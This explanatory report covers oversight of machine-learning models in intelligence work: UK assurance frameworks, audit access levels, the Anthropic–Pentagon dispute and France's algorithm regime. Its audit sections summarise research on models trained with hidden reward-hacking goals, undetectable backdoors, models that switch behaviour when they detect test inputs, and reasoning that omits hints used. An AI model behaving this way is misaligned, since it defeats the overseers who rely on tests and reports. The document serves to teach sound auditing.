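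The records are most useful together. A log entry showing that someone lowered a threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 means little without a test report that gives the false-alarm rate at both settings.

The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and British agencies already know the format. GCHQ has published Bailo, a program that manages machine-learning models and keeps their cards in one place. For *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia about models that agencies obtain from outside. One official complained that people could "just write down an opinion on the model card".

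Powell and Oswald think the cards' main weakness is that they rarely separate claims from evidence. For example, "performs well on Gulf Arabic" is a claim, and the evidence for it might be that the model correctly transcribed 412 of 500 test recordings, with a link to the recordings.

A card also usually describes one model, while many systems chain several together. Suppose one program matches airline bookings to people, and a second scores each person. If the first merges the bookings of two men called Ali Hassan, the second will score them as one person. The second program's card could be entirely accurate and still not show this error.

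Powell and Oswald therefore proposed a longer "system card" for UK national security and recommended that agencies try it out. It would give results at several thresholds, the rate of incidents in live use and the date of the next review. The people who fill it in would not assess it. Powell and Oswald also suggested a review near the end of an authorised data retention period. This would at least make an agency consider whether it may keep a model after deleting its training data, a question the British code on bulk datasets leaves open.

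If a company runs the model, the agency may never receive old versions of it. Powell and Oswald want contracts to allow spot checks and to require the company to preserve a time-stamped copy of the system when harm occurs. Keeping a copy of every version would be safer, because a wrong selection may go unnoticed for months.

### From the 2023 framework to the 2025 aid

Two sets of questions could help a British reviewer use these records. The older set comes from *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), which drew on interviews and focus groups with 14 people, mainly officials, police and lawyers. The paper groups its questions under six factors: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. The questions include whether artificial data would work in place of real people's data, and how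 much control users have over thresholds.

The framework gives no score or verdict. Some of the lawyers interviewed for it feared that numbers would create false confidence. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist who helped create the framework, once expected to be able to quantify intrusion into privacy, but said in Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* that she was not sure anyone ever would.

Calder also chairs the Technology Advisory Panel, the expert group that advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (April 2025) builds on the 2023 framework. It contains 26 questions arranged by the four stages of a model's life, from the first idea to the use of its results, followed by nine for an overall evaluation.

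| Stage | Some of the Panel's questions, paraphrased | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Why is the past a good guide to future behaviour here, and why won't a fixed rule do? Who may change the settings, and when? | Purpose statement, parameter log |
| Development | Do the training, test and operational data match in detail, quality and bias? Did anyone intervene by hand during training? | Data provenance record, model card, test report |
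| Operation | Can staff stop a run partway to avoid producing unnecessary results? Do results arrive faster than people can inspect them? | Purpose statement, decision log |
| Exploitation of results | Do results go straight into the training data of this model or another? What happens after a result leads to harm? | Data provenance record, incident reports |

An agency will probably find the question about the past the hardest to answer well, because smugglers have good reason to change their habits. The question about training data is nearly as important, because it concerns the loop in which a model's own selections become its training data.

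Eleven of the aid's 26 questions concern development. The Technology Advisory Panel expects the answers to come from "the model card and warrantry", presumably meaning the warrant paperwork, so an agency without a model card would struggle to answer many of the questions.

The US framework of 2020 includes a question about which version made a particular selection. The Panel doesn't ask this, but it does ask whether an agency's processes would "hold up to evidential scrutiny", which seems hard to do without a version log. The Panel also doesn't suggest how many errors are too many. Unlike the 2025 aid, the Technology Advisory Panel's *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022), an earlier list about data collection and analysis, marks the factors that usually carry more weight, such as the urgency of the need.

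### What standing does the aid have?

The aid is not the Commissioner's policy, and agencies have no duty to use it. IPCO (2025) explained when it released the aid that the Panel makes no decisions and that its advice cannot constrain a Judicial Commissioner. Inspectors could still use the aid as a guide for interviews. A month before the release, IPCO (2025) announced that its inspections would include discussions of how agencies use AI.

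The Technology Advisory Panel also states that the aid is not the legal test of proportionality. Janjeva and colleagues, drawing on a 2013 Supreme Court case, set out that test in four parts: the aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right, the measure must be rationally connected to the aim, there must be no less intrusive measure available, and the measure must strike a fair balance between the individual and the community.

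Janjeva and colleagues want practitioners to ask how intrusion grows as a tool covers more people. But in *Bridges* (2020), a case about police cameras that scanned faces in crowds, the Court of Appeal held that a negligible effect on one man did not carry more weight because many others were affected too. The court found the scanning unlawful on other grounds. An agency could therefore report a worrying increase in intrusion as a tool covers more people and still pass the fair-balance part of the legal test.

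Good answers to a reviewer's questions don't protect an agency that has broken the law. Janjeva and colleagues cite a 2023 warning from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that describing a failure as a risk does not excuse an actual breach.

### A worked review

Suppose a British agency holds airline bookings under a Part 7 warrant. Every month, a model scores about two million travellers on how closely they resemble known couriers in a weapons-smuggling network. Analysts receive the details of everyone who scores at least 0.90, usually about 300 people. The agency and all its figures are invented. A reviewer asks the agency four of the Panel's questions.

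| Question | The agency's answer | Satisfactory? |
|---|---|---|
| Why not use a fixed rule, and why is the past a good guide? | "We tried our old rule and the model on a year of bookings that neither had used. Each selected 3,600 travellers. Of 60 couriers later confirmed from other sources, the rule found 21 and the model 39. The network changed its routes in March. The model found 34 of 46 couriers before that and 5 of 14 afterwards, so we now retrain it every quarter." | Yes |
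| Who may change the settings, and when? | "Only the head of the analysis team. After a warning about a shipment, the head lowered the threshold to 0.85 on 12 May and restored it on 26 May. The model selected 362 people in that fortnight. The reason and both changes are in the log." | Yes |
| Does the model intrude more on some communities? | "No. It does not use ethnicity, religion or nationality." | No |
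| Do results become training data without human intervention? | "No. An analyst reviews every result before we use it for training." | No |

The Technology Advisory Panel says its questions have no correct or incorrect answers, but a reviewer can still judge whether an answer contains anything to check. The answer about the fixed rule gives reproducible counts and includes a result that the agency might have preferred to leave out. The reviewer can also use it to calculate that only about 1 per cent of the model's selections were confirmed couriers. The legal test determines whether that is good enough.

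The answer about settings is useful because a reviewer can check it against other records. The decision log should contain 362 selections for that fortnight, and every selection with a score between 0.85 and 0.90 should date from those two weeks. If one dates from April, somebody either changed the threshold without recording it or added a traveller by hand.

The question about communities concerned the model's effects, but the answer describes its inputs. Bookings include names, dates and destinations. A booking to Jeddah just before the Hajj is strong evidence of a passenger's religion, and the Panel specifically asks about sensitive facts that can be inferred.

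The reviewer should ask for the selection rate on pilgrimage flights. If those flights carried 40,000 of the month's two million travellers and accounted for 60 of its 300 selections, their passengers were about 12 times as likely to be selected as everyone else. Some of that difference might reflect where the known couriers flew, but the agency would have to show that. The agency can calculate the rate without recording anyone's religion.

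The last answer in the table is probably true, but an analyst's review doesn't break the feedback loop if the agency then uses a mark such as "worth pursuing" as a training label for "courier". The data provenance record should include the number of courier examples that the agency first noticed through the model. If that were 240 out of 300, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt that retraining had taught the model much about couriers it had missed.

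### The agency writes its own records

All these answers come from the organisation under review. One of Powell and Oswald's interviewees warned that internal assessors risk "marking your own homework favourably". Janjeva and colleagues cite legal scholars who worry that people may shape pre-project assessments to support the assumptions behind a policy rather than challenge them.

Agencies have given their overseers false information. According to Computer Weekly, IPCO told the BBC that MI5 had misled IPCO into amending a draft report about a violent neo-Nazi who was an MI5 agent. That case did not involve machine learning, but a reviewer who asks how a model works depends at least as much on the agency's explanation.

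Records kept honestly can still contain errors, and a single mistyped number can make a proper selection impossible to trace. IPCO counted 113 errors in MI5's handling of bulk personal datasets in 2024, up from 43 the year before. Most were typing mistakes in people's details or in identifiers such as phone numbers. The increase followed stricter MI5 audits of the reasons staff had recorded for examining the data, so a low number of reported incidents may only mean that little checking was done.

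People close to the system disagree about how far reviewers should rely on trust. The Technology Advisory Panel can legally demand documents but had never done so as of 2025. Calder told Computer Weekly that the arrangement works well because it rests on trust, and that a more formal one would be bureaucratic. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International replied that MI5 had known for years about serious failures in its data handling without telling its overseers, and said that "we must verify, not trust alone".

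Routine checks of the records need not imply that anyone is lying, and trust would not have revealed MI5's typing mistakes. Calder may well be right, though, that agencies explain more to people they trust.

### How can a reviewer cross-check the records?

A false entry is easy to write in one document but much harder to make consistent with several other records, especially if different people or organisations keep them.

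A reviewer can check the records by rebuilding a past selection. The reviewer picks a traveller from the analysts' case files, so that the team running the model doesn't choose the example. The agency then retrieves the model version, threshold and booking data as they stood on the day of the selection, and runs the model again. Suppose the log gives a score of 0.88 on 19 May, when the threshold was 0.85. If the rerun also produces 0.88, apart from tiny rounding differences, the records agree.

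A result of 0.79 would need an explanation. The booking data might have changed since May, or the log might list the wrong version. Someone might also have added the traveller by hand and filled in a score afterwards.

Rebuilding one case shows little about whether the rest of the log is accurate. If one entry in 20 were wrong, a random sample of 60 entries would contain at least one wrong entry about 95 per cent of the time.

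The agency could also use a different model for the rerun. To guard against this, it can give the reviewer a digital fingerprint of each version on the day that version goes into use. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's file, and changing even one setting changes the code. The reviewer can keep the code without storing a secret model.

The reviewer should compare the dates in the records. A test report dated 3 March can't describe a version that engineers trained on 20 March. If training began in June on a dataset whose authorisation ended in May, the agency may have broken the law. The reviewer should use dates from outside the agency wherever possible. IPCO considers the warrants itself, so it can compare its own copies with the agency's data provenance record.

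Suppliers may have useful records as well. When IPCO investigated a housing ministry whose contractors had used covert human sources without authorisation, it found that the ministry held little more than a sanitised summary. The contractors provided more information and their own records of what had happened. A company that supplies a model will probably have delivery dates, version numbers and fault reports that a reviewer can compare with the agency's own records.

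A reviewer needs enough records to rerun a reported test. In the invented example, the agency reported that its model had found 39 of 60 couriers. A reviewer who reruns the test with the same model version, threshold and bookings should get exactly 39. That would confirm the arithmetic, but the test might still be unfair.

The reviewer should therefore check whether any of the 60 couriers also appeared in the training data. If 15 did, and the model found all of them, it found only 24 of the other 45. Its success rate on new cases would then be 53 per cent instead of 65. Testing the model on new cases would reveal more but requires a different kind of access.

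These checks take time and technical skill. According to Computer Weekly, IPCO contracts each of the Panel's six members for 20 days a year, a total of 120 days for all their work. The agency's engineers could automate the reruns, as long as the reviewer picks the cases and watches the results.

Cross-checks can also conflict with privacy. To rebuild a selection, the agency must keep the traveller's booking data as it stood at the time, perhaps past its normal deletion date. To check the people the model rejected, the agency might have to keep a suspicion score for each of two million travellers, which would itself be a sensitive database. Keeping the data for everyone selected and for a random 1,000 of those rejected each month would be a reasonable compromise, if the warrant allowed it. Janjeva and colleagues raise a similar problem with training data, which an agency may need to keep longer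 in case it has to return to an earlier model.

A reviewer who checks only existing model records will miss any model that has none. To look for undocumented models, the reviewer can draw 50 recent leads from the case files and ask analysts which program, if any, first flagged each name. If an analyst names a tool that is missing from the agency's inventory, the reviewer has found an undocumented model.

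## What can a reviewer learn from a model that its outputs do not show?

An agency's records cover only the people a model has already scored. A reviewer who can run the model can also learn how it would have scored someone slightly different from a person in those records, and a reviewer who can inspect its internal settings may learn why. Each further kind of access requires skills that fewer people have and exposes more secret information.

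Suppose a British agency uses a model to rank people as possible buyers for a weapons-smuggling ring. Engineers removed nationality from the data before training, but the data still include the countries people regularly send money to. Most of the known buyers were Moldovan, so the model learned to give higher scores to people who send small sums to Moldova. These transfers are a proxy for nationality, meaning they stand in for information missing from the data.

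### Four kinds of access

| Access | What it can detect | What it misses | Skills and facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past outputs and logs | Groups that the model selects unusually often, and changes over time | The cause of a difference, and cases that have not arisen | A statistician and a secure reading room |
| Black-box access, with the reviewer's own test cases | Whether changing a particular detail changes the score | Details nobody thought to change, and rare or hidden triggers | A statistician, someone who knows the data, and a test copy on the agency's system |
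| White-box access | Which inputs and internal features drive the scores, including unsuspected ones | Why the model learned them, and some planted behaviour | Machine-learning engineers, and secure computers powerful enough to run the model |
| Training data, code and staff | Where a fault came from and who knew about it | How the finished model behaves, unless the reviewer can also run it | Data engineers and investigators cleared to see the underlying intelligence |

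*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls the last kind "outside-the-box" access. This isn't strictly a higher level of access, because a reviewer may see the training data without seeing the model's settings. The paper also describes "grey-box" access, in which an auditor sees some internal information, such as the probability a language model gives each possible word.

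In the example, the logs might show that Moldovans are 2 per cent of the people scored but 11 per cent of the leads. The model may be using a proxy for nationality, or Moldovans in this dataset may travel more often on the ring's routes, which would be a better reason to select them. The reviewer can compare Moldovans with other people who have similar travel, but the two groups may still differ in ways the logs don't record.

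### How do paired test cases reveal the proxy?

In a paired test, the reviewer copies a record, changes one detail and runs the model on both versions. Here the reviewer changes the destination of the transfers from Moldova to Portugal. If the model always gives the same score to the same record, a single pair with different scores proves that the model uses the destination. The reviewer needs more pairs to measure how much the destination affects the score.

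Most people score so far below the threshold that the change would not affect whether the model selects them, so the reviewer takes 400 records that score close to the threshold. Suppose the model selects only the Moldovan version in 38 pairs, only the Portuguese version in 2, and both or neither in the other 360. Sending money to Moldova then raises the selection rate near the threshold by (38 − 2) ÷ 400, or 9 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 6 and 12 points.

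The number of pairs needed depends on the difference the reviewer wants to be able to detect:

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × d ÷ D²

Here D is the difference in selection rates and d is the share of pairs in which the two results differ. The constant gives the reviewer an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The table assumes that in 2 per cent of pairs the result changes in the opposite direction.

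| Difference in selection rates | Share of pairs with different results | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 14% | 110 |
| 5 points | 9% | 280 |
| 2 points | 6% | 1,200 |
| 1 point | 5% | 3,900 |

Comparing the scores themselves takes fewer pairs because it includes changes that don't cross the threshold. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10, about 200 pairs are enough to detect an average shift of 0.02. A language model's answers may vary from run to run, so the reviewer should run each version several times and average the results.

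If the change made no difference in any of the 400 pairs, the reviewer could be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 0.75 per cent of similar cases. But that result would apply only to the transfers. The model might also have learned from calls to Chișinău, the Moldovan capital, and those calls would still be in its input after the reviewer had redirected the money. Changing everything connected with Moldova would be too broad, because it would also remove real evidence, such as a meeting there with a known smuggler.

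The agency might answer that the ring operates from Moldova, so the transfers are relevant evidence. The reviewer can check that claim against what analysts later found. Suppose that, among leads with similar scores, analysts confirmed 3 of 300 people who sent money to Moldova and 15 of 300 who didn't. Then the model would be giving the transfers far too much weight. If the two groups had the same confirmation rate, the agency would have a better case, although the law might still forbid the practice.

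### What does inspecting the model add?

White-box access helps most with proxies that nobody suspected. If the model is a random forest, an engineer can list every yes-or-no test in every tree and might find that many trees test for calls to one Moldovan mobile network. With hundreds of trees, nobody can work out the combined effect of those tests by reading the list, but the reviewer now knows to run paired tests on the calls as well.

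An engineer can calculate a neural network's gradient, which is how much the score would change if each input changed very slightly. For a person described by 500 measures, this takes one calculation, while changing the measures one at a time takes 500 runs. Casper and colleagues note that many black-box methods are slow ways of estimating gradients that white-box access provides directly.

An engineer can also train a simple program, called a probe, to predict a fact from the model's internal values. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a language model treats conservative and liberal users differently. If a probe can't predict from those values which kind of user is writing, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment than any set of example answers.

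If a probe failed to predict nationality from the smuggling model's internal values, that would be reassuring, though the probe might be too crude. If it succeeded, the model would contain that information but might not use it. The engineer could then remove the information from the internal values and repeat the paired tests. If the gap fell from 9 points to 1, the model was almost certainly using nationality. To train the probe, the reviewer would need the nationalities of at least a few hundred people, which the agency may not have recorded.

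Neither technique explains where the fault came from. The training data might show that 84 of the 120 known buyers were Moldovan because the agency had infiltrated a single network. The code might show that engineers deleted the nationality column but kept the transfers, and one of them might remember warning a manager about this. This information affects the remedy, because deleting the transfers as well might only lead the model to rely on the calls, whereas adding buyers from other networks would correct the cause.

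### Do auditors find more when they have more access?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to see more than a model's outputs. Up to January 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had mostly been limited to black-box access, which let them submit inputs and see outputs but not examine the model's internal workings. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows their tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues based their argument mainly on a review of earlier research and did not compare auditors with different levels of access.

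*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a comparison. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the system that graded it during training. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the model's settings and training data, and all found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed. With four teams and one model, the result is suggestive at best, and it doesn't separate the benefit of having the settings from that of having the data.

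A larger experiment had a different result. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent audit them using various tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only black-box access. This may be partly because a language model's answers in conversation can reveal its hidden behaviour. A reviewer can't question a model that returns only a score, so white-box access may be more useful for the smuggling model.

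*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests produce results from the actual system, work on any type of model, and carry less risk than stronger access. Google went further in 2021, when it claimed while lobbying the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. The claim is partly right, because source code shows little about what a model has learned. But it does not justify denying auditors the model's settings and training data, which contain or determine what it learned.

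### Behaviour that testing cannot find

A random test is unlikely to trigger rare behaviour. If the model behaves strangely for one record in a million, a reviewer needs about three million random tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that behaviour at least once.

Deliberate tampering can be far harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that whoever trains a model can add a backdoor (a secret way to change its results) that no feasible amount of black-box testing will reveal. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, codes that are easy to check but that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

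For example, the smuggling model might treat the pence in a list of payments as a signature on the rest of the record. It would give a low score to any record with a valid signature and score all others normally. A smuggler with the key could adjust the pence in a few payments to avoid selection. A reviewer without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one such record.

An engineer with white-box access might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. But for certain simpler types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with all the settings and the training data. The trainer alters only the random numbers used in training, so a reviewer would have to control how those numbers were chosen. The proofs that these backdoors stay hidden assume that the underlying cryptography is secure.

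The theorem matters most when an agency buys a model from a supplier it doesn't fully trust, because passing every test would not prove that the model had no backdoors. The theorem doesn't limit the search for ordinary faults such as the Moldovan proxy, which nobody deliberately hid.

### How reliable are explanations?

Agencies may offer software that explains individual scores. For a score of 0.87, it might report that frequent travel added 0.20, a new SIM card 0.15 and transfers to Moldova 0.02. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, produce such lists with only black-box access, by altering the record many times and measuring how the score changes.

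These lists can mislead by accident. If the model uses both transfers and calls to Moldova, a tool may divide the credit between them, so each looks unimportant. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that black-box explanations often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision.

A developer can deliberately mislead tools that explain a model by testing it on altered records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that used only race to decide whether a defendant was high-risk. When a record looked artificial, as the tools' altered records do, the model followed a harmless rule instead, so the explanations often named an irrelevant factor as the main one. The same trick could defeat a paired test, which compares a model's outputs for two records that differ in one detail. A reviewer should therefore make changes that leave a record plausible.

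White-box explanations can fail too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned parameters of trained image models with random numbers. Some methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's output still highlighted nearly the same parts, so the highlights can't have depended much on what the model had learned.

A language model's fluent explanations can persuade people of wrong answers, and may also misdescribe how the model reached its answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

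Reviewers can still use an explanation to come up with paired tests. If the software reports that a new SIM card added 0.15 to the score, the reviewer can replace the new card with an old one and see whether the score falls by about that much. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions, developers should use models simple enough to read in the first place. A reviewer can ask the agency to train a short decision tree on the same data. If the tree finds nearly as many buyers as the existing model, the agency has little reason to use a model that nobody can read.

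### When the agency bought the model

An agency that rents a commercial model may have no more access to it than its reviewer does. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the agency sends text and receives answers, and the supplier may be able to change the model without telling anyone. If it runs on the agency's own computers, the supplier may still refuse to disclose the training data.

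In one such arrangement, Anthropic supplies the US Department of War (the Pentagon) with Claude Gov, a version of its language model for national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department or a contractor has deployed it. The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic trains a replacement, which the department and cloud companies test with prompts that imitate real work before anyone may use it.

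This arrangement therefore makes unannounced changes unlikely, but a replacement model can still behave differently. A reviewer can keep the paired cases from an earlier test and rerun them on every new version. If Moldova added 9 percentage points to the selection rate under the old model and 15 under the new one, the agency should have to explain the increase before switching. The supplier must not see the cases, or it could train the next version to pass them.

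### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and do some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

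Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve, and that existing law was not written to address those changes. The company also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon replied that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools. Zeale reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, argued that the department would never engage in mass domestic surveillance because it is already unlawful. He also said that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception.

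On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had stopped relying on its claim that the company had secret access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that officials had continued to discuss a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, and cited news reports that the NSA had begun to deploy it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier.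 In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, on an exclusion under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers a supplier who manipulates a product to deny some of its functions, even with good motives. Anthropic argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military can't use AI "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

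The exclusion under the 2018 law is still in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

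### Can contract terms replace public oversight?

The restrictions in Anthropic's contract could not work as oversight because nobody outside the government could check whether the department followed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or an admission.

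Contract terms are also easy to replace. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A company may give up a restriction to win a sale, and people under surveillance are not parties to the contract.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected officials, not companies, should set these limits. But its assurance that mass surveillance is already unlawful depends on what the law counts as surveillance. The rules on searching data collected under Section 702 may not cover a model that scores every stored message, including messages that Americans wrote. An agency using such a model could sincerely believe it was acting lawfully while doing much of what Anthropic feared.

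Contracts can do more for oversight by giving reviewers access than by banning particular uses. Besides the spot checks and preserved copies that Powell and Oswald recommend, an agency could require a supplier to announce new versions and let a cleared reviewer test them. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see these scores, but an oversight body with the right powers could presumably ask the department for them.

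The fear that a supplier might secretly alter a model is also a reason to test every supplier. Lin found that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases. The theorem on backdoors gives one possible reason, but it applies equally to every company that trains models and is not evidence that any of them has planted a backdoor.

### Leaks, cost and exposure of methods

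Agencies can object that a reviewer who inspects a model might leak it. A stolen copy would help an adversary practise avoiding selection, and the training data might expose informants. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work on site, so the model never leaves the developer's computers. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Intelligence agencies already give clearances to contractors and engineers, so two or three cleared reviewers should add little risk.

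If an agency won't allow direct inspection, the reviewer can design the tests and the agency can run them. Casper and colleagues describe one arrangement in which auditors develop tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to be run on the real model and data, so no secret settings leave the agency. Because the agency sees the tests, the reviewer should hand over the cases only on the day of the run, watch the run and check the model's digital fingerprint.

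Publication is the more serious risk to methods. If smugglers read that the model looks for new SIM cards, they will keep their old ones. But the reviewer can publish the number of pairs, the size of the difference and whether the agency corrected it, and put the name of the feature in a classified annex.

Specialist time limits white-box inspection more than paired testing. IPCO contracts its technical panel for 120 days a year. If a paired test took a specialist 5 days and a white-box inspection took 60, the panel could complete 24 paired tests or two inspections a year, and nothing else. It would do better to run paired tests on every model that selects people and reserve inspection for models that fail them or could lead to someone's arrest or death.

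## Which oversight bodies have examined models, and what did they find?

An oversight body can examine an agency's policies on AI, its records, a model's results or the model itself. American inspectors general have looked mainly at policies and inventories. In France, an independent commission examines the settings of each detection program before the intelligence services may use it. These programs may be rules written by people rather than machine-learning models. The French example is therefore more useful for showing how much access an overseer can have than for showing how to judge a machine-learning model.

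### How do France's detection algorithms work?

The French law that La Quadrature du Net challenged before the CJEU lets the intelligence services search everyone's connection data, such as who contacted whom and when, for suspicious behaviour. Parliament introduced this "algorithm technique" in July 2015 as a counter-terrorism trial, and it is now Article L. 851-3 of the Internal Security Code. The software analyses the data as it passes through phone and internet companies' networks.

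Jourda (2026), in *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, explained to the French Senate how intelligence services get an algorithm authorised. Only six services may request one, including the DGSE, which works abroad, and the DGSI, which works inside France. The Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR), an independent oversight commission, gives an opinion on whether the algorithm is necessary and proportionate, and the prime minister then decides. A separate office under the prime minister, the GIC, runs the software. The first authorisation lasts two months, and each renewal lasts four.

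Suppose the DGSI has noticed that members of a terrorist network often take a new phone, call one of three foreign numbers and stop using the phone within a day. It could request an algorithm that looks for this pattern. If the algorithm found a match, the DGSI would not learn whose phone it was until the prime minister gave a second authorisation, again after an opinion from the CNCTR. The DGSI would then have 60 days to use the data before destroying it. Data that triggers no alert must be destroyed immediately.

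The second authorisation limits the damage a faulty algorithm can do. If a mistaken setting matched 50,000 ordinary phones, the DGSI would have only 50,000 anonymous alerts. Because the GIC runs the software, the service requesting an algorithm also doesn't write all the records about it. But the GIC is not fully independent, because it answers to the prime minister, who authorises the surveillance.

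This French regime applies only to software running on the networks of communications companies, so it wouldn't cover a program that ranks people in files the DGSI already holds.

### What does the CNCTR check?

The CNCTR has "permanent, complete and direct" access to the algorithms and to the data that services collect after an alert. The services and the GIC must also tell it about every change to an algorithm or its parameters. In reply to questions from Jourda, the commission wrote that it closely examines the parameters and operation of each proposed algorithm. It then discusses them with the GIC and the service, sometimes over several rounds, until they have adjusted the parameters or even the underlying modelling.

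Although the law doesn't require it, in practice the CNCTR also takes part in the design work. This lets it object while changes are still easy to make, but people who helped design an algorithm may be slower to find fault with it later.

The CNCTR also receives some evidence about results, because each renewal request must state how many detections the algorithm made and analyse how relevant they were. If a service reported 120 alerts in four months and judged six relevant, the commission could calculate a precision of 5 per cent. But the service writes the analysis itself, and "relevant" might mean only that someone deserved a closer look.

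Misses are much harder to check because data that triggered no alert is destroyed. This protects the people concerned but leaves the CNCTR with no rejected cases to sample. The commission could instead ask the GIC to run an algorithm on old connection data from, say, 30 people later convicted of terrorism, and count how many it flagged. Jourda does not mention any such test.

Probably none of the algorithms is a machine-learning model. Jourda describes a program that cross-references data by following a finite series of instructions based on the services' experience. The parliamentary intelligence delegation, a joint committee of both houses, wrote in May 2026 that the algorithms are not a "black box" and rely on narrowly targeted criteria. A commission of judges and parliamentarians can read a rule about three foreign numbers and object to it. If they examined a random forest like SKYNET's,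 they would see hundreds of decision trees and need paired tests and error rates to make sense of it.

### What have the French algorithms achieved?

The services put eight algorithms into use between 2017 and May 2026, and six were still running at the end of that period. The delegation attributed the small number to the staff needed and the roughly 18 months it took to design each one. It found that results varied with the purpose and that some algorithms had not performed as hoped. It thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions because the algorithms take time to calibrate.

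That point is fair for a recent algorithm but weaker for one that has run for most of the nine years. Jourda adds that repeated changes in the law may have held back new algorithms. Her report gives no figures for alerts or errors and no reason why two of the eight algorithms stopped. They may have failed, or the threat they were designed to detect may have passed.

The CNCTR has concluded that the technique is not mass surveillance, because it doesn't let the services learn what large numbers of identifiable people are doing. The second authorisation supports this argument by restricting what the services can see, but the argument doesn't address the CJEU's concern about analysing everyone's data.

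### Why did the Constitutional Council intervene?

| Date | Change to the French regime |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Parliament allows algorithms on connection data, as a trial and only against terrorism |
| July 2021 | Parliament makes the technique permanent and adds full web addresses (URLs) |
| July 2024 | Parliament adds national defence and foreign interference, until July 2028 |
| June 2025 | The Constitutional Council strikes down an extension to organised crime, and the use of URLs |
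| April 2026 | The government proposes to restore both, with new limits |

An algorithm can learn more about a person from full web addresses (URLs) than from ordinary connection data. Connection data might show that a phone contacted a search engine, while the URL of the results page often contains the words the person searched for. In 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, asked for a new trial period before the services used URLs. The government refused, according to an amendment that opponents of the 2026 bill tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

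In 2025 France's Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, struck down a provision in a drug-trafficking law that extended the use of algorithms to organised crime. It also struck down a 2021 rule on URLs, which it could review because the new law amended it. The judges objected that Parliament had allowed large-scale automated analysis of data that could reveal the content of people's communications, without limiting which web addresses the software could use.

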